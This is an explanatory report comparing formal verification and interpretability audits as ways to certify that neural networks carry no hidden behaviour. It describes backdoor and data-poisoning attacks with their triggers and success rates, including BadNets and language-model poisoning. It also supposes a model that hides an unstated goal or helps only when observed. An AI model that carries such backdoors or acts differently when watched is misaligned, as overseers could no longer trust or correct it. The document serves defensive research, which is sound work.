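# Certifying that a neural network has no hidden behaviour: formal verification and interpretability audits compared

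## What does it mean to certify that a network has no hidden behaviour?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeated correction on examples, and nobody writes down what each weight is for. Engineers therefore judge a finished network mostly by counting its mistakes on inputs not used in training. A network can pass every such test and still misbehave on inputs nobody tried. *Hidden behaviour* is behaviour that ordinary testing does not reveal, whether someone planted it or it arose in training. Certifying that a network has none means signing a definite statement about it, on evidence good enough for a buyer, a regulator or the developer to rely on.

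In the best-known example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to classify American traffic signs as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. A version trained on clean data classified 90.0% of ordinary test images correctly. A version trained on tampered data classified 89.3% correctly, so a customer who checked only overall accuracy would have noticed nothing wrong. But when a yellow square the size of a sticky note appeared on a stop sign, the tampered network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign 90.3% of the time. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

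A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone planted and that activates when the input contains a particular feature, called the *trigger*. Here the trigger is the yellow square. The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs on which adding the trigger produces the attacker's chosen output, here 90.3%.

In a language model, which takes in text and continues it, the trigger can be a phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that contained a few tampered documents. The number of tampered documents needed to create a backdoor hardly changed with the size of the model. Anthropic, the AI developer that ran the study with two British institutes, puts that number at about 250, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The backdoor was mild,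 making the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase, and whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour is unknown.

A date could also be the trigger. A coding assistant might write sound programs until a prompt mentions a day some months after its release, which few tests before the release would contain. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a case involving a topic in a released model. The security company tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, and found serious vulnerabilities in 19% of the code it wrote under neutral instructions. The figure was 27.2% when the instructions said the work was for an industrial control system in Tibet, a detail with no bearing on the programming task. An automated judge scored the code and was 91% accurate on a sample of 85 responses that a person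 had also scored. CrowdStrike could not establish the cause and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code.

### Where hidden behaviour comes from

An attacker can plant hidden behaviour in several ways. Training data is the most exposed, because developers collect much of it from the public web and cannot check every document. Anyone who trains or stores the network can also change its weights. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who sends a network's design to an outside trainer and receives trained weights back. That trainer can alter the data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand. An attacker can also tamper with the network after training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a backdoor-detection programme at the American intelligence research agency IARPA, describes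 direct edits to a language model's weights that need far fewer examples than retraining does.

The architecture, or the plan of layers and connections, can also carry a hidden behaviour. Reese and colleagues regard this as the easier case for an inspector, since most networks follow published designs and any departure needs explaining. Training also uses random numbers to set the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different networks even without tampering. Anthropic allowed for this by training three copies of every configuration. A trainer who chooses these numbers deliberately, instead of drawing them at random, gains some influence over the result without changing any data.

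A network can have hidden behaviour that no attacker planted. Networks learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass because most photographs of cows show a field, and Reese and colleagues found that a person who discovers a shortcut can sometimes exploit it just like a planted trigger. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) reports the same phenomenon. Its method was meant to prove that classifiers of handwritten digits contain no backdoor, but it found triggers with a fairly high success rate in some supposedly benign networks.

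Records of who trained a network, and on what data, can support the claim that nobody tampered with it. But a carmaker needs a certificate that no small sticker will make the network read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and training records cannot support that claim.

### Three claims of rising strength

"No hidden behaviour" is a claim about every input the network could receive, including those nobody has thought of. In that form it is too vague to prove or refute. The phrase is used for at least three more precise claims, which differ considerably in what they guarantee.

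The weakest is the *fixed-form claim*: no trigger of a stated form works on most inputs. Write f(x) for the network's output on input x, and x ⊕ s for the same input with trigger s added. Choose a set S of triggers (say, every patch of three by three pixels at every position), a target output t and a threshold θ (say, 90%). The claim is then:

for every trigger s in S, the share of inputs x for which f(x ⊕ s) = t is below θ.

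Pham and Sun define the absence of a backdoor in essentially this way, for one patch size and one target class at a time. Their definition requires the same patch to be in the same place on every image, so it excludes triggers that vary freely from image to image. Because every term in the formula is definite, the formula is a *specification*, an exact statement of what a proof has to establish and for which inputs.

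The choices of S and θ determine what a certificate rules out. A certificate for small patches does not cover a tint over the whole picture, and Reese and colleagues built networks with such triggers. A threshold of 90% does not rule out a trigger that works on one input in five. Reese and colleagues point out that such a trigger can still be useful to an attacker who gets many attempts. At a success rate of 20%, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success.

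The *any-form claim* drops the restriction: no trigger of any form works. Read literally, it is false of every useful classifier, because pasting a speed-limit sign over the whole of a stop sign changes the output, and should. The claim therefore needs a standard of correct behaviour. Gu and colleagues take an honestly trained network as the standard, and they let the trigger be any property of the input on which the tampered network's answer departs from the honest one. More generally, let A(x) be the set of acceptable outputs on input x. The claim becomes:

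for every possible input x, f(x) belongs to A(x).

That is a far larger demand than it first appears, because some property always picks out exactly the inputs on which a network makes mistakes, so ruling out every trigger means ruling out every mistake. The formula is still mathematically sound, and an engineer can fill in A for narrow requirements, such as that a controller's output must stay under a limit or that a model must never print a certain password. Nobody has a checkable A for "is this a stop sign?" across all possible images, or for "is this good advice?" across all possible conversations. A customer who owned the honestly trained network would not need the doubtful copy.

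The strongest claim is the *no-unstated-goal claim*, that the model pursues no aim beyond those its developer has declared. A goal can affect behaviour without a trigger. For example, a model might tilt its advice slightly towards one supplier across thousands of conversations while every answer stays within the acceptable range, so even a proof that f(x) belongs to A(x) everywhere would not exclude such a goal. No accepted mathematical definition turns this claim into a specification, partly because the same outputs can fit several goals. An assistant that aims to help and one that helps only when observed produce the same transcripts under observation. An engineer can specify a substitute, such as a list of situations with a forbidden action for each, but a proof would then cover only that list.

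### How far testing goes

Testing does give a guarantee, and the arithmetic shows its reach. Suppose that a network fails on a fraction p of the inputs in some distribution, and that a tester draws n inputs from that distribution independently and at random. The probability that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that n clean tests leave plausible:

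p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, which is 3 divided by the number of tests. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is nearly −3. A bound of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

The bound holds only for the distribution the tests came from. If someone puts yellow squares on stop signs, the images come from a different distribution, and the sign classifier fails on nine in ten of them, no matter how many ordinary street photographs it was tested on.

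In practice, a tester cannot try every possible trigger, because there are too many. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a realistic vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, possible five-token triggers. A machine that tried a billion of them every second would need more than 300 million years. The number is also very large for small images. A grey patch of three by three pixels with 256 shades per pixel has about 5 × 10²¹ versions, and each can be placed in 676 positions on a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels. Reese and colleagues mention that triggers can also be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, and they judge traditional detection methods to be computationally infeasible for large language models.

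Confirming a suspected trigger, by contrast, takes few tests. If testers already suspected the yellow square, stamping it on two stop signs would expose the tampered classifier with a probability of about 99%. The DeepSeek case falls between these extremes. CrowdStrike sent the model 30,250 prompts, 250 for each of 121 variations in wording, and no single response could have revealed a rise from 19% to 27.2%. The testers also had a hunch about where to look, and they acknowledge that political biases were to some extent easy to anticipate.

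### What separates a certificate from a search

A certifier is any procedure that takes a network and a specification and either approves the network or does not. It is *sound* if it never approves a network that violates the specification, and *complete* if it approves every network that meets the specification. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a certifier that approves nothing is sound and one that approves everything is complete.

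Random testing, with approval after n clean results, is complete as long as the tester scores the outputs correctly, because every good network passes. It is unsound because a network with a rare trigger will usually pass too, so a buyer can receive a certificate for a bad network. Pham and Sun's verifier returns "safe", "unsafe" with a working trigger, or "unknown". It is incomplete because it can return "unknown" for a network with no backdoor, which leaves the buyer of a good network without a certificate. Its "safe" verdict depends on random samples of images, so the verifier is sound only up to a probability of error that the user sets in advance.

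Access also affects what an examiner can establish. With *white-box* access, the examiner sees the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to an output. With *black-box* access, the examiner sees only inputs and outputs, like someone using a model over the internet. Examiners don't always use the access they have. The customer in the road-sign example has the weights but checks only accuracy.

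Finding a backdoor, removing one and certifying that there is none require different evidence, though people often conflate them. One working trigger is enough to show that a backdoor exists, and anyone can check that it works. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence because, as Reese and colleagues put it, false negatives are always possible.

Removal has its own uncertainty. Further training on clean data may leave the backdoor in place: when Gu and colleagues retrained their American sign classifier on Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while a Swedish network derived from an honest one lost only about two points. The IARPA programme scored attempts at removal with a measure called fidelity:

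fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

ASR stands for attack success rate. A removal that eliminates the backdoor without reducing accuracy scores 1. On a language-model leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best of seven entries scored 0.52. Even a perfect score would cover only the triggers that the evaluators had planted. The report treats complete removal as an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

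### Two approaches

*Formal verification* means computing a mathematical proof that a network meets a specification on every input in a stated set. A verifier tracks whole sets of inputs through the network's arithmetic, while a test follows one input at a time. *Certified robustness* is a closely related guarantee that no change to the input or the training data, within a stated size, can change a prediction. Both can address the fixed-form claim and the parts of the any-form claim for which someone can write down the acceptable outputs. Both need a specification, and the computation grows quickly with the size of the network. Pham and Sun, for example, worked with digit classifiers that take only 784 pixels as input.

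An *interpretability audit* is a search for hidden behaviour that uses a model's internal workings, often together with conversation and tests. It needs no formula, so it can at least be used to examine the claim that a model has no unstated goal. Some evidence suggests that hidden behaviour leaves traces inside the network. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their sign classifier that became active only when the trigger was present. However, they found them by comparing images with and without a trigger they already knew, and an auditor has no such images to compare. Reese and colleagues report a similar dependence on prior knowledge in language models. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, detected backdoor behaviour well, but sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more readable components, had difficulty isolating a backdoor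 without labelled examples.

Investigators decide how far to trust an audit method by testing it on *model organisms*, models deliberately given a known hidden behaviour so that the method's findings can be scored. The IARPA programme trained 19,264 networks for such tests, about half of them with backdoors. These tests give error rates for the kinds of behaviour that the evaluators planted, and an auditor who uses the method on an unfamiliar model has to argue that those rates also apply there.

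## How does formal verification prove a statement about a network?

Most research on verifying neural networks concerns a simpler statement than the absence of a backdoor: small changes to one given input do not change the network's answer. Researchers call this property *local robustness*. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, define it for a classifier that computes a score fᵢ(x) for each class i and picks the class with the highest score. Take an input x whose correct class is c, and a distance ε. The network is locally robust at x if:

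for every x′ within distance ε of x, the class with the highest score fᵢ(x′) is c.

Under the usual measure of distance, every number in the input can change at once, each by at most ε. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so even changing each by at most one brightness step gives far more variants than anyone could test, but a proof can cover them all.

For each wrong class j, a verifier searches for the smallest value that the margin f_c(x′) − f_j(x′) can take within the allowed distance of x. If this minimum is positive for every j, the network meets the definition of robustness at x. An x′ with a negative margin is a *counterexample*, and anyone can check it by running the network once.

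The same method works for other specifications that consist of a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local specifications, which cover inputs close to one sample, from global ones, which do not depend on a sample. Global specifications give stronger guarantees, but they are hard to write for images and text, because a single pixel has no clear meaning of its own.

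### Bounding the output

A typical network alternates between forming weighted sums of its inputs and applying a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The most common choice of function in verification research is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

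At most one of h₁ and h₂ is above zero at a time, so y is the distance between the two inputs and its true maximum is 1. Suppose a customer wants a proof that y always stays below 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation is *interval bounds*, which track only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and the same holds for h₂. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but loose, because h₁ reaches 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, while h₂ reaches 1 only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Interval bounds ignore the fact that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. A verifier that relies on them is therefore sound but incomplete. It cannot prove the true claim that y stays below 1.5, and no counterexample exists, so it returns "unknown".

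*Linear relaxation* keeps part of the lost connection. Methods such as DeepPoly and CROWN enclose each neuron between two straight lines and express them in terms of the inputs. If z, the sum entering a ReLU, lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

Any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, and newer versions of CROWN adjust α to tighten the final bound. The ReLU needs no relaxation when z cannot change sign, because it then either always passes z on unchanged or always outputs zero. A neuron is *unstable* if z can have either sign.

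In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper lines are:

h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1) / 2
h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1) / 2

When the verifier adds them, x₁ and x₂ cancel, leaving y ≤ 1. That proves the customer's claim with little more computation than interval bounds require.

Linear relaxation fails too on a slightly larger network, which adds a third neuron, h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and outputs s = h₁ + h₂ + h₃. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, h₃ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly, so s is twice the larger input and its true maximum is 2. The linear bound is x₁ + x₂ + 1, which reaches 3 when both inputs are 1. At that point h₁ and h₂ are both zero, but the upper lines allow each to be one half. A verifier using only these bounds therefore returns "unknown" for the true claim that s stays below 2.5.

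This slack can accumulate from layer to layer in larger networks. Singh and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which verifiers that use more computation give tighter bounds. Some tools use other shapes, such as zonotopes and star sets, which also track how quantities depend on one another.

### Splitting the problem into cases

The slack disappears when the verifier handles the two signs of x₁ − x₂ separately. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1, and s = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If x₁ < x₂, the same limits hold with the inputs swapped. These two cases cover every input, so they prove both claims.

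*Branch and bound* automates this reasoning:

1. Compute bounds for the whole set of inputs.
2. Stop if the bounds prove the claim, or if a trial input violates it.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and split the problem into two cases, one for each sign of its input.
4. Repeat the procedure on each case, dropping every case that the bounds prove.

After enough splits, no unstable neurons remain. The network is then a linear function in each case, and standard methods find its exact maximum. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given unlimited time and exact arithmetic. With a time limit, it may stop before resolving every case.

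A verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving the ranges of x₁ and x₂ produces four squares, and even interval bounds give y ≤ 1 on each. This works well with few inputs, but halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel digit image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

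Other exact methods use general-purpose solvers for the case analysis. A satisfiability solver treats the sign of each unstable neuron as a true-or-false choice and tries combinations of these choices. When a combination leads to a contradiction, the solver records the cause and skips every other combination that contains it. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines this technique with bounds on the network.

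*Mixed-integer programming* optimises a linear quantity when some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron h = ReLU(z), it uses a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0, so the four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, they give the same upper line as linear relaxation. The exact and approximate methods are therefore closely related, and the exact one takes more computation because it requires a to be exactly 0 or 1.

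### What NP-completeness implies

A network with n unstable neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs. Solvers usually avoid examining most of them, but Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that a general shortcut is unlikely to exist. According to Singh and colleagues' summary of the result, robustness verification for ReLU networks is decidable, meaning that some procedure always reaches the right answer, but it is *NP-complete*. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case.

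One of those problems, 3-SAT, can be expressed as a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − c) outputs 0 when the clause holds and 1 when it fails. If a is negated in the clause, 1 − a replaces a. Adding the outputs for all clauses gives a network whose total can reach 0 only if the formula has a solution. A few more neurons exclude values between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

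This result concerns the hardest networks of each size, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, includes 100 networks that Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Trying every assignment of 100 variables would take about 10³⁰ trials, yet three tools solved all 100 instances in the 2025 competition, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

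NP-completeness also does not rule out verifiers that are fast and sound but sometimes return "unknown". Developers can make "unknown" less common by training a network so that its bounds stay tight, although Singh and colleagues warn that this can reduce accuracy. Faster computers would help little with the hardest cases. If the work doubles with every added neuron, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more neurons in the same time.

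### How large a network can verifiers handle?

VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, gives the best public record of what current tools can do. An *instance* is one network with one specification and a time limit, and a *benchmark* is a group of related instances. A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect result. The instances of a benchmark usually share a total of six hours, so most have time limits of seconds to minutes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances. The networks range from about 100 weights to 138 million.

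α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, won in both 2025 and 2026. In the main track of 2025, it solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The total is less impressive than it looks, because 1,080 of the instances concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights. The table shows its 2025 results on seven benchmarks from the main and extended tracks.

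| Benchmark | Weights | Numbers in the input | Time limit per instance | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Photographs, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 137 | 38 | 25 |
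| Photographs, large network (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | about 20 minutes on average | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | up to 480 seconds | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Small vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 125 | 0 | 75 |

Verification tools have improved a lot on the aircraft benchmark. Its networks have 300 neurons each. They take five measurements of the positions and movements of two aircraft and output advice on whether to turn. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 instances with a time limit of under two minutes per instance. Because the inputs have a physical meaning, engineers can write specifications for whole regions of flight conditions instead of small neighbourhoods around sample points.

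The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance on VGG16, a photograph classifier with 138 million weights, but left 75 of 200 open on transformers with fewer than 76,000. Some of the VGG16 specifications allow a change to only a single pixel, which leaves few neurons unstable, although others cover all 150,528 input values. The transformer benchmark also excludes cases that a simple bound could prove and cases where an attack had already found a counterexample, so α,β-CROWN's 62.5% success rate there applies only to harder cases.

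A few entries in the results are not proofs. SobolBox, a tool from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, searches for violations by sampling and can report that a property holds when it finds none. Its developer describes such reports as high-confidence but unsound. On the 3-SAT networks, where the organisers know the right answers, it found 10 counterexamples and received 33 penalties. The Vanderbilt University tool NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances as proved, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the same 200, so at least 19 of NNV's reports conflict with a counterexample. NNV's developers note that one of its methods for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees. A buyer would need to know which method produced a "verified" result.

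### Transformers and language models

Language models use the *transformer* architecture, which is harder to bound than a plain ReLU network. Its central operation, attention, determines how much each part of the input influences the others. It multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, then applies softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into proportions. A verifier can represent a ReLU exactly after one split, because a ReLU consists of two straight pieces. The multiplication and softmax are curved, so straight-line bounds on them remain approximate however often the verifier splits. Researchers are still working on tighter bounds. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), for example, treats softmax as an exact optimisation problem.

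The transformers in the competition are simplified image classifiers with two or three layers and three attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel. Kaulen and colleagues report that the designers shrank the networks because verification is so difficult, and replaced the usual method of rescaling values between layers with a simpler one. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Three tools solved all 21 instances of another benchmark, which uses image-generating networks with 500,000 to 68 million weights, some of which contain vision transformers. But those networks take only five numbers as input, and each specification limits these to small ranges.

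The competition's sentence benchmark is closer to language, but the proof leaves out the language model. Its designers used Sentence-BERT, a transformer, to turn each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. They then trained a classifier with 128 hidden neurons to recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. For each sentence, they generated paraphrases and misspelt versions and drew the smallest box around the embeddings of these variants. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A new paraphrase could fall outside the box, and a point inside it need not correspond to any real sentence.

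DeepSeek-R1, the model in CrowdStrike's test, has 671 billion weights, nearly nine million times as many as the larger of the competition's small vision transformers and almost 5,000 times as many as its largest photograph classifier. Singh and colleagues point out that verification methods can scale to networks with millions of neurons or more than 100 layers, so the gap may narrow for some specifications. Language models are also harder to verify because they produce text one token at a time and feed each token back in as input. A proof about a 500-token answer has to follow 500 successive passes through the network, and the number of possible inputs multiplies at each step.

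Some researchers aim for a weaker guarantee on large models. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) is an attempt to bound probabilities. Such bounds, like those from random testing, do not rule out a rare trigger.

### Why a robustness certificate does not rule out a backdoor

A local robustness proof covers small changes to one chosen input. In the vision-transformer benchmark, each colour value may move by 1/255 of its full range, which a person would not notice. Another benchmark tests whether an indoor object classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre. The yellow square in *BadNets* changes a few pixels by a large amount, so the altered stop sign is far outside the range such a proof covers.

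A network with a backdoor can therefore pass every robustness check that a clean network passes. Suppose a tampered sign classifier behaves exactly like a clean one unless a yellow square is present. No image within a distance of 1/255 of an ordinary photograph contains a yellow square, so the two networks agree on all of those images. Any robustness proof for the clean network at that photograph is also valid for the tampered one. Checking a million ordinary photographs instead of 200 would not reveal the backdoor.

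Enlarging the neighbourhood until it includes the yellow square does not help either. If every colour value can change enough to create the square anywhere on any sign, the neighbourhood also contains pictures of different signs. The specification would require the network to call all of them stop signs, so a useful classifier should fail it.

Failing a robustness check is equally weak evidence of a backdoor, because small changes tailored to a single photograph can fool many ordinary networks. On the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of 45 instances and proved none, although the designers had trained the classifiers on standard data without intending to add a backdoor.

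A robustness proof covers every small change to one fixed input, while a proof of the fixed-form claim has to cover every trigger in the stated set, large or small, across many inputs. Verifiers can use the same bounds and case splits for both, but the fixed-form claim needs a specification that describes the triggers.

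## Can a verifier prove that a network has no trigger?

A verifier can prove that a small image classifier has no small patch trigger, up to a stated probability of error. Pham and Sun describe their 2022 method as the first to do so formally. It addresses the fixed-form claim that no patch of a chosen shape, stamped at one fixed position, makes the network assign a fraction θ or more of images to a target class t.

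### One patch for many images

A trigger has to work on many images with its pixel values unchanged, and Pham and Sun include this requirement in the constraints they solve.

To analyse a three by three pixel patch at a given position on a given 28 by 28 digit image, the method treats the nine pixels under the patch as unknowns between 0 and 1 and leaves the other 775 unchanged. It then uses DeepPoly, the linear relaxation described earlier, to bound each class's score in terms of the nine unknowns. DeepPoly is a form of *abstract interpretation* (computing with sets that enclose every possible value). Adding the condition that t has the highest score gives a constraint φ(s) that any patch s must satisfy to fool the network on this image.

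For a set of K images, the method combines the constraints:

φ₁(s) and φ₂(s) and … and φ_K(s)

The same nine unknowns, s, appear in the constraints for every image. If no values of s satisfy all the constraints, no patch at that position fools the network on all K images. When this holds at each of the 676 positions, the set of images is "safe", and the proof has covered all 5 × 10²¹ possible patches without trying any of them.

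If a solver finds an s that satisfies the list, the patch may still fail on the real network, because the bounds are loose. The method then searches for a working patch by numerical optimisation. It returns "unsafe" if it finds one and "unknown" if it does not.

Using the same unknown patch values for every image lets the verifier prove that many sets of images have no trigger, where checking each image separately would fail. Suppose the patch is a single pixel of brightness s. The network outputs t on one image only if s is above 0.6, and on another only if s is below 0.4. An attacker can fool the network on either image, but no single patch works on both.

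### From sets of images to a success rate

A "safe" result for five images proves only that no single patch fools the network on all five. Pham and Sun test many random sets of images to reach a claim about success rates. If a patch with success rate θ exists, it fools the network on all K images of a random set with probability θᴷ. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, this is about 0.59, so at most 41% of random sets can be safe. If nearly every set is safe, no such patch exists.

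A sequential test decides when the evidence is sufficient. With a margin of 0.01 on either side of 0.4095 (the exact value of 1 − 0.9⁵), it compares two hypotheses about the share of safe sets, p₀ = 0.4195 and p₁ = 0.3995. After n sets, z of them safe, it computes:

R = (p₁/p₀)ᶻ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᶻ

With both error parameters at 0.01, the test approves the network once R falls to 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. Each safe set multiplies R by 0.952, so 95 safe sets in a row are enough. Pham and Sun's example is a digit classifier with three hidden layers of ten neurons. The test took exactly 95 sets for target digit 0 and 188 for target digit 2. By the formula, 133 of those 188 sets were safe and 55 were not.

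The final claim is therefore statistical, although each "safe" result it relies on is a proof. The method would wrongly approve a network with a sufficiently effective trigger about 1% of the time, and running it separately for ten target digits could raise that error rate to 10%. The claim holds only for images like those in the test set. Because of the margin, the 1% figure strictly applies to triggers that succeed at least 90.3% of the time.

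Ninety-five sets are more than needed to test for a 90% trigger. If one existed, the chance of six safe sets in a row would be below 0.5%. The sequential test needs more sets because it has to distinguish a 42% share of safe sets from a 40% share, but it can approve a network even when the verifier returns "unknown" for many sets.

Weak triggers are much harder to rule out. A patch with a 20% success rate fools the network on all five images of a random set with probability 0.00032, so a tester would need about 14,400 safe sets in a row to rule it out with 99% confidence. Smaller sets would reduce that number, but Pham and Sun point out that an attacker can often find a patch that fools a network on one image or a few, and a verifier cannot certify such sets as safe.

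### Results on digit classifiers

Pham and Sun tested 51 networks trained on clean images of handwritten digits. Most had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, and the largest had 1,024 neurons per layer. For each network and each of the ten target digits, they took the first 100 test images, leaving out those the network misclassified or already assigned to the target. In 455 of the 510 cases, they proved that no three-by-three patch makes the network assign all the remaining images to the target. Run times for the small networks ranged from 14 seconds to almost six hours. These results involve no sampling error, but the claim is weak because it still allows a patch that works on 99 images out of 100.

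They ran the full statistical method on only six of the small networks. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, it approved three networks for all ten target digits and a fourth for nine. The average time per digit was 32 minutes for a network with 30 hidden neurons and nearly eight hours for one with 250. When they lowered θ to 0.8, the smaller network took 56 minutes and the larger one reached the ten-hour limit.

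To check that the method also finds real backdoors, Pham and Sun trained another 45 networks on data in which 20% of the images had a white square in one corner. The backdoor worked in 33 of them, and the method recovered the exact white square in all 33, taking 50 seconds on average. An auditor would face a harder task, because Pham and Sun ran the search only on images where they had already confirmed that the planted square worked, and an auditor cannot select images that way without knowing the trigger.

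### Using standard verifiers

*VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) splits the same problem into checks that existing verification tools can run. It defines a trigger as a patch that sends all but at most k images of a test set to the target class, so a trigger must work on at least one of any k + 1 images. VPN takes the images one at a time and uses a standard verifier to check whether any pixel values in a patch of a given size and position produce a given class. If the verifier rules this out for every position and class on k + 1 images, the network has no trigger of that size.

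When the verifier finds suitable pixel values, VPN tries them on the rest of the test set. If they fail on too many images, VPN excludes those exact values and calls the verifier again. This can repeat for a very long time. In the single-pixel example, the verifier might return 0.7, which fails on the other image, then 0.71, then 0.72. If the search reaches its time limit, the published algorithm records the same result as when the verifier proves that no patch exists. The verdict "poisoning free" is therefore sound only if no search timed out.

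The experiments found triggers but did not prove that any network had none. In two digit classifiers trained on tampered data, VPN found patches that worked on about 95% to 97% of images. In a traffic-sign classifier with about 140,000 weights, the search took 85 minutes and found a patch that worked on just over 30% of images, while the planted trigger, a Firefox logo, worked on all of them. In a revised abstract, Sun and colleagues call the verifier's counterexamples "potential triggers" and say they validate them by testing.

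For larger networks, they also proposed training a small network on the same data, searching it for triggers, and trying the resulting patches on the large one. The traffic-sign patch worked on 60% of images in a network more than three times as large. This method can expose a backdoor, but a proof that the small network has no trigger does not automatically hold for the large one.

A trigger proof takes more than a series of robustness proofs. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, analysed whether some patch sends every input in a stated region to the target class, when each patch pixel can take only finitely many values. This problem has a "for all" statement inside a "there exists" statement, whereas robustness is only a "for all" statement. Wurm proved that the trigger problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class one level above the one that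 contains robustness verification. No method can therefore settle every case with a number of robustness checks that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, unless complexity classes that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

Random sampling avoids this extra level. Once the images are fixed, anyone can check a proposed patch by running the network once per image, so the search for a patch is an NP problem, like the search for a robustness counterexample. Because the images are only a sample, Pham and Sun's claim is only statistical.

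Wurm also found a problem with searches that let pixels take any value in a range, when real pixels have only certain shades. In one constructed network, a pixel value of 0 or 1 never produces the target class, but the impossible value of ½ always does. Such a search may therefore find a trigger that no real image could contain. A proof that no trigger exists is still valid, because it covers the whole range, including the real shades.

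### Triggers that nobody planted

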